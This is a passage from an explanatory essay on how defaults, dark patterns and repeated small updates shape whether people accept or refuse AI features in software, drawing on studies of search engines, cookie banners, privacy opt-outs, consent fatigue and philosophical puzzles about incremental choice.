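A third group helps show whether people kept Bing because they liked it or because they forgot about it. The researchers paid this group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose a search engine. Four weeks after the experiment began, they made about 22% of their searches on Bing, compared with 40% for the group that had switched for two days and then heard no more about it. The third group had longer to get used to Bing, so a growing taste for it can't explain the two-day group's much higher share. Many people in the two-day group had probably never decided to keep Bing.

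From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of switching was negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive, meaning that they never reconsider their search engine. Their model does not account separately for present bias, so it would treat someone who meant to switch back but kept putting it off much the same as someone who had forgotten. The 42% in the exit survey also includes both groups.

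The experiment also provides an argument for default-on features. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they were free to choose, and two thirds of those said it was better than expected. People sometimes underrate what they haven't used, and a default can get them to try it. A company that turns on email summaries by default can reasonably hope for the same result.

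But trying something is different from being left with it. The researchers simulated making Bing the default in every browser. Bing's market share rose by 39 percentage points, but users were worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many ended up with a search engine they liked much less. When the researchers simulated giving people Bing first and asking them to choose later, Google's share fell by 15 points and users were about as well off as before. That is another reason for the mail company to ask users after a month whether they want to keep a feature.

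How far the results apply to an AI feature is uncertain. Participants knew about the change because they had made it themselves, whereas a person whose mail program changes overnight may not know a setting exists. That would make people more likely to keep an AI feature than to keep Bing. But a bad summary at the top of every thread regularly reminds them of the feature, while two search engines can look similar. The participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general, and none of the results come from phones.

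In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe an experiment that should more closely resemble an update. In some of its 15 conditions, a small program on the participant's iPhone automatically changes the search engine, and in a later phase the researchers check whether the change lasts. They were still collecting data when they wrote the description.

### Tick boxes, and a failed replication

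Some of the earliest online evidence that people keep defaults comes from privacy settings. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 people who had just completed an online health survey for permission to contact them about other surveys. Some saw an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48% ticked it. Others saw an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96% counted as having agreed because they left it empty. When the researchers ticked the boxes in advance, which reversed the defaults, 74% agreed with the first wording and 69% with the second.

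The first two boxes differed in both wording and default, so a second experiment with 235 people varied the two separately, using "yes" and "no" buttons. With the "Notify me" wording, 60% agreed when "no" was already selected, 89% when "yes" was, and 88% when neither was and they had to pick one. Compared with having no default, preselecting "no" lowered agreement by 28 percentage points, while preselecting "yes" raised it by only one. This supports the Firefox developer's worry that people may miss a feature they would have accepted. It also suggests the company can reach most of those people by asking them to choose, without preselecting "yes".

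Those percentages now look less reliable. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the second experiment in a preregistered study of 1,920 Americans and found no default effect. Overall, 61% agreed under both opt-in and opt-out. The wording made a large difference, with 92% agreeing when it was "Notify me" and only 29% when it was "Do NOT notify me". Many people may have clicked "yes" to the negative version when they meant that they wanted to hear about more surveys.

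The original experiment had only about 39 people for each version of the question, and Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that such a small sample may have produced a false or exaggerated result. They also suggest that attitudes to online surveys have changed. Their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people complete small tasks for money, so an invitation to more surveys was in effect an offer of work. Most of them probably already knew whether they wanted it, and a default has less influence on such people.

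The same participants answered a question about organ donation, and here the default did matter. When they had to opt in, 62.5% agreed to be donors, compared with 73.5% when they had to opt out. The original 2003 experiment had found 42% and 82%, so the gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 11 in the repeat.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Pooling the studies should make this estimate steadier than one from any single study. If people are evenly divided between two options, an effect of this size means that about 63% end up with an option when it is the default and about 37% when the other one is. The gap of about 26 percentage points is close to the 27% reported in a summary by Columbia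 Business School, where most of the researchers worked.

However, White and colleagues point out that many of these studies found no effect or a negative one, and that 98% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences in the effect, not chance. A mail company that knew only the average effect could not confidently predict what would happen to its summaries.

Published studies may also be unrepresentative, since researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results. Academics have long argued about this bias in studies of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as defaults or smaller cafeteria portions. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, with what they called moderate publication bias.

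Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that this bias was the main finding. After they corrected for it, the average effect fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence for nudges remained. Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and also got roughly zero. They doubted that nudges have large and consistent effects, but made an exception for defaults.

The near-zero averages in these replies do not show that defaults do nothing. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both corrections assume the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the measured effects are positive, many negative results must have gone unpublished under that assumption. The same pattern could arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Replication Index used a method without this assumption and got an average of 0.37 for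 the positive effects, with a wide margin of error, from 0.14 to 0.60. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also used the Mertens study to illustrate what is wrong with such averages.

Trials outside universities give another reason to expect smaller effects than journals report. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Linos (2022) for this reason. That study compared nudges in academic journals with trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people doing what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. Many of the government trials changed the wording of a letter or an email, so the smaller figure is not an estimate for defaults, but it does show that published effects can be much larger than those found in ordinary practice.

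The evidence for defaults is better than for nudges in general, because it includes large effects on real behaviour, as in the pension plan and the search-engine experiment. For a given AI feature, an effect of anywhere from a few percentage points to several tens seems possible. The effect should be small where most people hold a firm view and are shown the choice, and large where they have no settled opinion or don't know the setting exists.

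Default effects can also shrink with time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi and colleagues, 2024) followed nine American pension plans and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. Employees changed jobs, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Where a plan also raised contributions automatically each year, many people opted out of the increases.

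A mail account has no equivalent of changing jobs. Its owner may keep it for decades, and the setting stays the same unless she or the company changes it. Some users will find the off switch, just as some participants in the search-engine experiment went back to Google, mostly in the first few weeks. But in the group that had switched to Bing for two days, Bing's share of searches then levelled off at about 40%, although almost none of the group had used Bing before.

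## Interface designs that make refusing harder than accepting

In most of the experiments on defaults, people saw both options plainly and could pick either in one step. A company designing its own screen can make refusing harder than accepting. When the hypothetical mail company introduces its agent, it could show "Yes" as a large blue button and "No" as a small grey link, put "No" on a second page, or offer only "Yes" and "Maybe later". These designs also affect people who actively choose, whereas a default mainly affects people who do nothing.

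Researchers call an interface design a dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, if it steers people towards what the company wants and against their own aims. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and keeps a public list of types. *Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026) reproduces the current list of 16, several of which could apply to AI features. Preselection chooses an option for people in advance, and obstruction puts barriers in their way. Nagging repeatedly interrupts people with the same request. Trick wording misleads them, and visual interference hides or disguises something they would expect to see clearly.

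Other researchers made their own lists, often with different names for the same thing. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025) describes how Colin Gray and colleagues reviewed more than 200 patterns in 2024 and arranged 64 types in a shared three-level ontology, or organised vocabulary. The upper two levels contain general strategies and the lowest contains specific designs, such as "false hierarchy", which makes one option more prominent than others that should have equal standing.

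### How much a screen changes the answer

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured how such designs affect people's answers. The researchers surveyed a sample of American adults about privacy, then told them that they had a heightened concern about privacy and that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan. The plan would be free at first and then have a monthly fee. At the end, the researchers explained that the plan did not exist.

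Participants in the control group could accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with one button for "Accept and continue (recommended)" and another for "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" then had to choose between accepting the plan and a sentence beginning "I do not wish to protect my data". A third group saw the same two screens, but those who still declined had to get through up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and were then asked whether they were sure.

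Strahilevitz (2022) reported in a presentation to California's privacy agency that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild design and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. Counting participants who abandoned the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

About 11% of the people shown the aggressive design quit, and 13% expressed anger, compared with 6% in the control group. The mild design more than doubled acceptance with almost no such reaction. When asked how free they had felt to refuse, on a scale where 7 meant perfectly free, the control group averaged 6.2 and the mild group 5.8. A company that watches for complaints would therefore learn little about whether a mild design had changed people's answers.

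In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, half saw a question with a double negative, which asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the free plan. A third of them answered yes and so accepted it, but only half of those who accepted knew that they had. The researchers also varied the monthly price, and 17% accepted at $38.99 compared with 20% at $8.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The first month was free and about three quarters of participants expected to cancel, so many probably thought they would never have to pay the monthly price.

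Dark patterns had their largest effect on people with less education. Among those with no more than a high-school diploma, acceptance rose from 7% without a dark pattern to 18% with one. Among those with a degree, it rose from 18% to 22%.

An AI feature is often free and people can usually turn it off later, so they have less reason to resist than these participants did. But people taking a paid survey may press whatever gets them to the end. Cookie banners, the pop-ups websites use to get permission to track visitors, provide evidence from ordinary browsing. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) first examined the pop-ups on 680 of the most visited websites in the United Kingdom. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere. Only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything.

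The researchers then recruited 40 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they visited. Each person saw each design several times over days or weeks. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a second page, but 93% of interactions with the pop-ups ended on the first. Some participants said afterwards that a pop-up had "forced them to accept", and others had feared the website would stop working if they refused.

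The researchers also found that acceptance fell by between 8 and 20 percentage points when the first page listed the purposes of the tracking or the companies that would receive the data. An email company might therefore get fewer acceptances if it wrote "The agent will read your mail and send replies in your name" than if it wrote "Meet your new assistant". The researchers also compared a pop-up that blocked the page with a bar that didn't. Among people who answered, acceptance was equally likely with either design, but people ignored the bar nearly four times as often. The bar is therefore the more considerate design, provided that the company treats no answer as a refusal.

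The sample was small, with only forty people. Most were young and university-educated, and many were recruited through a computer science department's mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that such people should be harder to steer than most. They may be right, but people who know about tracking may also be the most eager to press "reject all". Removing the button would then change their answers more than other people's.

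Larger experiments support the general result but not every detail. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes field experiments by Utz and colleagues with more than 80,000 website visitors, in which preselected boxes and highlighted buttons had fairly large effects. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that two later studies could not confirm the effect of highlighting a button in colour, perhaps because people had become used to it. One of them found that showing "decline" as a link instead of a button had a strong effect. Companies probably gain more from making the option to decline hard to see than from highlighting the accept button.

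### What companies do with AI features

None of these experiments involved AI features. The fullest study that does is *Imposing AI*. Over four months, Beignon and colleagues supplemented their own examples by asking colleagues, friends, relatives and followers on the social network Mastodon for more. They tagged the examples by strategy, such as "takes up space" or "unremovable", and rechecked the whole collection to see whether they could apply the tags reliably. They then compared the strategies with Gray's ontology.

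AI features often had the most prominent place on the screen. In Notion, a program for notes and documents, they took up nearly a third of the toolbar, and when a user selected text, the buttons nearest the cursor were for AI. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in the left toolbar, the right toolbar and the menu bar, and again whenever a user selected text. Many products gave AI a colourful or animated icon among plain black and white ones. By contrast, the setting that stops the social network X from training on a person's data was five steps away.

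Some products also exempted AI from the rules that applied to everything else, which the researchers classed as false hierarchy. Snapchat, for example, keeps its assistant in a fixed position in the chat list, while every other conversation moves down as newer ones arrive.

Other designs interfered with what people were trying to do. Pressing the space bar in Notion could open the AI assistant, while other commands required a slash, so people could easily open it by accident. Qwant, a French search engine, put a large AI answer above the ordinary results, which people had to scroll down to find. Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and when users closed it, a smaller message appeared about the same feature.

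The researchers classed several features as "bad defaults", meaning preset options that are not in the user's interest. YouTube began to dub videos automatically, and the researchers found that viewers could turn this off one video at a time, but not for all videos at once. Every new Notion database came with a field for AI summaries. Users could remove other fields with a "delete property" command, but for this one the menu offered only "ignore property". Companies also worded refusals as postponements, such as "maybe later", which lets them ask again.

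Beignon and colleagues found a second strategy in how companies present AI. The usual symbol is a spark, which suggests magic and gives little idea of what the feature does. Qwant called its AI answers "flash" responses, although they appeared well after the web results. Names such as Copilot and Companion suggest a helpful colleague. The researchers argue that both images raise expectations while preparing people for mistakes, since a magic trick may need another try and an assistant may need better instructions. This interpretation is plausible, but nobody asked users how they understood the icons and names.

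The study's collection of designs is not representative, since people who answer a call for examples of new AI buttons probably send in the irritating ones. The researchers therefore give no counts or percentages, and the collection can't show how common any of these designs is. They did not measure whether the designs made anyone use AI more, and they leave the question of whether users noticed them to future work. Some of the screens had changed before they submitted the paper.

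They also studied the designs mainly because of the energy and water that generative AI uses. They count a default as bad partly because it encourages that use, which they regard as against the long-term interests of users and everyone else. A person who likes having videos dubbed would not call dubbing by default bad for her, even if she objects to the energy and water it uses.

The study is good evidence that these designs exist in widely used products, but it did not measure how much they affect users' choices. The cookie banner results cannbe used to estimate this effect either, because users are prompted to answer a banner but not a toolbar. Removing a "no" button can turn refusals into acceptances, whereas moving an AI button closer to the cursor changes how often people click it.

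### Is "dark pattern" the right name?

Beignon and colleagues had trouble with the term themselves. Brignull first defined these patterns as tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to do, such as buying or signing up for something. But someone who clicks on a spark icon in a toolbar usually knows that she is about to use AI, and she loses nothing right away. The researchers concluded that these designs are meant to enforce adoption rather than to deceive, and that regulators can't act on them until they are better described.

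Brignull's definition still fits a few of their examples exactly, such as when someone presses the space bar in Notion and opens an assistant without meaning to. Whether the other examples count as dark patterns depends on whether a dark pattern has to deceive, and several researchers think it doesn't. Strahilevitz sorted the common types by how often they involve fraud. Hidden information and trick questions usually do, unpopular defaults sometimes do, and obstruction and nagging rarely or never do. Putting the "no" button on the fourth page doesn't mislead the people who reach it, but most people won't get that far.

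*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes that a design is dark if it lacks something people expect from a function of its kind and the difference benefits the company at the user's expense. This definition does not mention deception. The Notion field that users cannot delete meets the first condition, since people expect to be able to delete a field. WhatsApp's search bar now also leads to Meta's assistant, but it does not meet that condition because it still finds contacts and conversations. The second condition is harder to apply. An unwanted database field does its owner very little harm, and the definition does not specify how much harm is enough to count.

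Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) widen the idea of deception in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*. They argue that generative AI moves deception out of visible tricks and into default settings, automatic suggestions and conversation, where people tolerate it more easily. Their paper is mostly about chatbots, and they offer it as a starting point for discussion. They are right that a researcher who looks only for misleading buttons will miss a lot. But if every convenient default could count as deception, a spam filter might too, and the word would no longer distinguish designs that people have reason to object to from those they welcome.

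Most of what *Imposing AI* describes is arguably ordinary product promotion. Shops put new goods by the entrance, and we don't usually think this takes away customers' freedom. Something has to come first in a toolbar, just as some food has to come first in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria. A prominent button can also introduce people to a feature they turn out to like, as some did with Bing in the search-engine experiment, and people who don't want the feature can ignore the button. Beignon and colleagues did not study designers' intentions, and they accept that one motive could be to make AI accessible to new people.

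This argument is largely convincing where a design only makes AI more visible. The comparison with shops has a weak point, because a customer walks past the display once, while someone who works in Notion all day sees the same buttons hundreds of times, and they take up space that her own tools could have used. That gives her a reason to complain about the product, but it doesn't mean the company has taken a decision away from her.

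The defence is much weaker for designs that make refusing harder or lead people to start the feature by accident. A shop that promotes a new cereal does not put it in people's baskets, or tell those who put it back that they can decide later. "Dark pattern" seems a fair name for these designs, even when everyone can see what they do, because they get people to use the feature without giving them any reason to want it.

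Strahilevitz suggests a practical test for telling the two apart, the symmetry principle. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should also ask when they accept. If it keeps asking those who said no to reconsider, it should ask those who said yes just as often. By this standard, a mail company that offers "Maybe later" should also offer "Yes, for now". The principle allows an attractive icon or a good place in the toolbar, as long as the off switch is about as easy to find as the feature.

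Strahilevitz makes an exception for choices that few people would want, which he thinks designers may bury because a screen that gave every option equal space would be unusable. A company might claim this exception for its AI off switch because hardly anyone uses it, but usage could also be low because the switch is hard to find.

### Two cases about data

When AI companies ask people for their data, much can depend on a single screen. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began asking people on its free and paid consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Before that, it trained on them only if people switched on a setting, according to Wheeler's (2025) memo *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

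Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice about whether to allow training. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up and have until 8 October to respond, after which they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users could change their choice in settings at any time. The company would keep new and resumed chats for up to five years if users allowed training, and would keep its existing 30-day retention period if they didn't.

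Critics focused on the pop-up. The news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a large heading that announced updates to the company's terms and policies, with a big black "Accept" button below it. The permission to train was under the button in smaller print, next to a switch that was already on. According to the report, many people would probably press "Accept" without reading that far.

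BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* was more favourable. It called opting out "very easy" and pointed out that Anthropic would not turn on the data collection automatically. Nothing changed until a person responded, but Anthropic had preselected consent, so pressing the most obvious button turned the collection on. The screen combined an active choice with a default, so each side could describe it accurately and still disagree about whether it was opt-in.

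The screen met Simmons's conditions for silence better than the invented mail company's banner did. It announced the change, gave a deadline and included a way to refuse, and people could refuse without losing their account. It was weaker on making sure people knew what they were agreeing to. A heading about terms and policies suggests a legal notice, which people are used to accepting so that they can get on with their work, but the same click also settled the question about training.

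The number of people this affected is uncertain. In Johnson, Bellman and Lohse's experiment, preselecting "yes" had little effect, but participants were answering a single question with a button that did not also accept something else. Anthropic could have shown two equal buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse, and handled the terms separately. It would then have known what its users wanted, though it would probably have received fewer chats for training.

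Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reported on a study of six leading American developers. The study found that all six used people's chats to improve their models, and that some provided no way to opt out.

Anthropic at least brought the question to its users. Kraczon and Sherman studied what happens when people have to find the opt-out on their own. For the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, they examined how 38 companies and products let people stop the sale and sharing of their personal data. Many were data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, but five were AI developers or their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral.

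The two researchers separately went through each process in a clean browser window, using the same list of criteria and stopping just before submitting the request, then compared notes. None of the five AI entries had a clear link to an opt-out on its home page. All except Anthropic required people to log in before they could opt out. OpenAI's form let people ask the company to remove personal information from ChatGPT's responses but didn't let them opt out of having it sold or transferred.

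The study found preselected options at only four companies, none of them AI developers. One was the dating app Bumble, which had set a switch marked "Do not sell or share my personal information" to "Off". Bumble had greyed out the word "Off", so a person could easily think she had already refused. The same kind of double negative confused Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants.

OpenAI replied that it does not sell user data, although 9to5Mac thought the answer seemed both to deny and to confirm such sales. If a company sells no data, it doesn't need a form for opting out of sales, and the missing option is more a failure to explain this than an obstacle. The study's criteria are also broad. It classes a required login as manipulative, even though many state privacy laws allow companies to ask existing users to log in, and a company may need to know whose data to stop sharing. It lists Anthropic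 among the companies that made people submit several forms, yet also reports that Anthropic had no form and told people to change their settings, reject cookies and turn on a privacy signal in their browser.

Kraczon and Sherman did not watch ordinary people try to opt out or test the settings for AI features. Their firmest finding about the AI companies is that a visitor to the home page would not see a clear way to refuse. In the cookie experiment, the option to refuse was only one click beyond the first page, and people rarely went there.

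## How many small additions wear down a refusal

A company can give its users a fair chance to refuse each of twenty AI features and still leave most users with features they didn't want. Suppose the invented mail company offers its customer twenty features, one after another, and she wants none of them. Three calculations, using made-up numbers, show how she can still end up with some or all of them.

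### Noticing, resets and effort

**Noticing.** She notices each new feature with probability 0.9 and turns off every feature she notices. To refuse all 20, she has to notice all 20. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

People as careful as she is would miss two of the 20 features on average, and only about 12% of them would refuse all 20. She would need about a 97% chance of noticing each feature to have an even chance of catching them all.

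The chances of noticing each new feature are probably not independent, because someone who reads the release notes in March is likely to read them in April. If 90% of people noticed every feature and the rest noticed none, 90% would refuse all 20. A user may also get a second chance to notice a feature she missed, as when an unwanted summary appears again every morning. If she has another 0.9 chance of noticing each missed feature, her chance of refusing all 20 rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. She gets no such reminder of a feature that works in the background.

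**Resets.** She has turned a feature off, but each update has a 5% chance of turning it back on. The probability that her setting survives 12 updates is:

0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

With monthly updates, her refusal has a little over a 50% chance of lasting a year and about a 16% chance of lasting three. She can turn the feature off again if she notices that it is back.

**Effort.** Over the time she uses the program, each of the 20 features will annoy her as much as losing 2 minutes would, but each would take 3 minutes to find and turn off. Leaving each one on is therefore the rational choice, yet together they lose her the equivalent of 40 minutes. Turning them all off one by one would have taken 60 minutes, while a master switch that took 5 minutes to find would have saved her 35.

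She weighs each feature correctly and still does badly, because the only remedy is more trouble than each problem. She isn't procrastinating or forgetting anything. A single update wouldn't justify using the master switch either, since that would take 5 minutes and only 2 are at stake. The switch is worth using once she expects three or more features, but an incremental rollout never gives her three to consider together.

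The result depends on the features being only mildly annoying. If each one wasted ten minutes of her time, she would turn it off when it arrived.

### Kahn's small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which was the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. Travellers drove or flew when that suited them, and the railway lost so much business that it stopped running, though nobody had decided to do without it.

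Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Kahn imagines a hundred consumers whose individual choices together lead the market to a large decision. They might have voted against it if anyone had asked them, so consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. Kahn also says that a business makes larger decisions than its customers do, because it adds up what it expects many of them to do.

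Each customer of a mail company leaves the AI summaries on because turning them off isn't worth three minutes. The company sees that nearly everyone has summaries, concludes that people want an AI mail program, and stops maintaining the plain inbox.

Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary, says the remedy is to offer people the full range of alternatives in one large choice. It argues that markets offer small decisions and that only governments can offer large ones, though they often fail to. This seems too pessimistic for software, since a company can offer the large choice itself, as Mozilla did with Firefox's master switch. One traveller could not keep the railway open alone, but a mail company can turn off AI for one customer and leave it on for the next. Kahn's problem remains for anything a company must keep or drop for everyone, such as the old inbox.

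### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn showed that small steps can lead even a single person to an outcome she would never have chosen. In his thought experiment, from Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post explaining the case, describes 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. The wearer can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, but the highest settings are excruciating.

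Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, use a version in which the wearer receives $100,000 for each step up and can never step back down. Each step seems worth taking, because it brings a lot of money and no increase in pain that she can detect. If she takes them all, she ends up in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. Such circular preferences are irrational under the standard theory of rational choice, even though each one looks ordinary.

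According to the philosopher White (2017), the most common solution is to make a reasonable plan at the outset about when to stop, and then stick to it. A master switch resembles such a plan because the user decides once how much AI she wants and doesn't reopen the question with every update.

Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too rigid. Suppose the wearer plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. She is $100,000 richer and feels no different, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends keeping to plans by arguing that if she breaks hers once, she can expect to keep going to the top setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before then, since the top setting is plainly unacceptable.

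Their own solution relies on "vague projects", which are aims, such as writing a book, that no single moment completes or ruins. Reading one more newspaper article instead of working won't prevent the book from being written, but doing so every time will. To be rational, the writer must work often enough overall, but she doesn't have to work at any particular moment. She can also rationally put the newspaper down now, even if one more article would have done no harm. In the same way, the wearer can rationally stop turning the dial because she wants a fairly painless life, even though the next step, taken alone, would leave her better off. If she were only ever going to receive one offer, however, she should take the money.

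A translator who wants her letters to remain her own has a vague project, which one suggested reply will not end but twenty AI features might. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, she can reasonably refuse the next feature for the sake of the whole project, without showing that this particular feature does any damage. This gives users an answer to a common defence of small updates, that one more button does very little harm, even though that is often true.

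Other philosophers doubt the argument. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that it fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. He compares the difficulty to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a post on the same blog, objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, so each small increase in pain matters a little. White considers both the plan and the vague project incomplete solutions.

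The graded view seems right for most of the annoyance that software causes. Two minutes is a small, definite loss, and twenty such losses add up to 40 minutes whether or not anyone has a vague project. The translator's concern fits Tenenbaum and Raffman's account better, because she cares about what her correspondence as a whole becomes, and it would be odd for her to blame each button for a twentieth of the damage.

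### Where the comparison with software fails

The self-torturer can never turn the dial back, but people can undo many software updates. A user who dislikes her mail program after twenty new features can turn them all off and get back something close to the old program. Trying a feature is therefore much less risky for her, and she needs a plan in advance much less than the self-torturer does.

She is worse off than the self-torturer in other ways. He gets an explicit offer at each step, knows that more will follow and receives a fortune for accepting. She may not be asked or warned about what comes next, and she may get nothing she wanted in return.

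Going back also becomes harder as the features accumulate, unless one switch turns them all off. At 3 minutes each, undoing twenty features takes her an hour. Some effects outlast the feature. If an agent has answered her clients within a minute for a year, they may take a reply the next morning as a sign that something is wrong. The old program may also be gone by then.

### Asking again and again

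Asking people about each change can prevent changes from going unnoticed, but people who face many requests may stop reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button labels that emphasised that the decision was voluntary, made people less likely to agree. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell thought that years of licence agreements had trained people to click through anything similar, although the clicks they recorded can't confirm this explanation on their own.

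Newer figures come from coding agents, which are AI models that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many of them ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for its work. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no when a question seems worth reading.

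Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to describe a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

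The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue explains only part of the result. More than four in five testers let the dangerous command through even at the start, which suggests that many already had the habit of approving requests.

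Some users reduced or turned off the questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the permission checks.

Asking people more often doesn't always change their answers. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied cookie banners on thousands of websites that American participants visited over a week. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and half at most once an hour. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

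These results may be compatible. Cookie banners offer roughly the same choice on every website, so a person can settle on an answer and repeat it without reading. A permission request describes a different command each time, so a habitual answer will sometimes be wrong. Requests about AI features are more like permission requests. Someone who has clicked "OK" for a summary, a suggested reply and a new icon may also click "OK" for an agent that writes to her clients.

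People can also conclude that refusing is useless. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow regard this resignation as a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Their article concerns personal data rather than AI features, and it proposes a theory without measuring how many people have given up.

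The theory carries over fairly easily, because a refusal that may not last is worth less. Suppose a feature would cause the mail user 4 minutes of annoyance over two years. It is worth spending 3 minutes to remove it for good. But if she expects an update to bring it back after a year, removing it would spare her only 2 minutes of annoyance. She is then better off leaving it on, as someone who wanted it would, even though she still doesn't want it.

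### Refusals that do not last

Some designs make people refuse the same thing repeatedly. Beignon and colleagues found companies offering "maybe later" in place of "no". They also report that Skype often invited people to use Copilot as soon as they opened the program, whether or not they wanted it. Vargas (2026) made this common complaint the theme of an opinion piece, *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, writing that software which promises to understand us "still can’t remember when we’ve said no".

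The calculation for resets also applies to repeated invitations. If a person has a 5% chance of accepting each time, because she is tired or presses the wrong button, she has a 46% chance of accepting at least one of 12 invitations. The real chance is probably lower, since someone who has already refused eleven times is likely to keep refusing. But if the company stops asking once she accepts, she has to refuse every invitation to keep the feature off.

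She may also think she has refused when she has not. In the cookie experiment, 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner without choosing meant rejecting cookies. Most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance. A person who closes an invitation to try an AI feature could easily make the same mistake.

Other products have no single setting that turns off the whole feature. *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI* (Selland, 2026) describes Workout Buddy, an Apple feature that talks to people while they exercise. Selland had apparently agreed to it by clicking through a screen during an update. Selland took several workouts to find the off switch, which applied to only one type of exercise, so the voice turned off for weightlifting still spoke on the elliptical trainer. This is one person's account, but it shows how a company can split even a single feature into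 several decisions.

Knutsson (2026) reports in *How to get rid of unwanted AI on your phone* that people cannot permanently turn off Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. They can add "-AI" to a search or choose a filter that shows only web links. Someone who relies on typing "-AI" has to refuse again with every search, and gets an AI answer whenever she forgets.

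There is much less good evidence that updates switch AI features back on. One of the few documented cases comes from Beignon and colleagues, who found that a refusal in Google Play was not permanent. Most other accounts are complaints that do not record the software version or the setting before and after the update. Some of these people may have seen a new feature that resembled the old one, or bought a phone that did not carry over their settings. That would be just as annoying, but the company would need to fix a different problem. A researcher could test whether updates reverse a refusal by turning off every AI setting in a product, installing a year of updates and checking the settings after each one.

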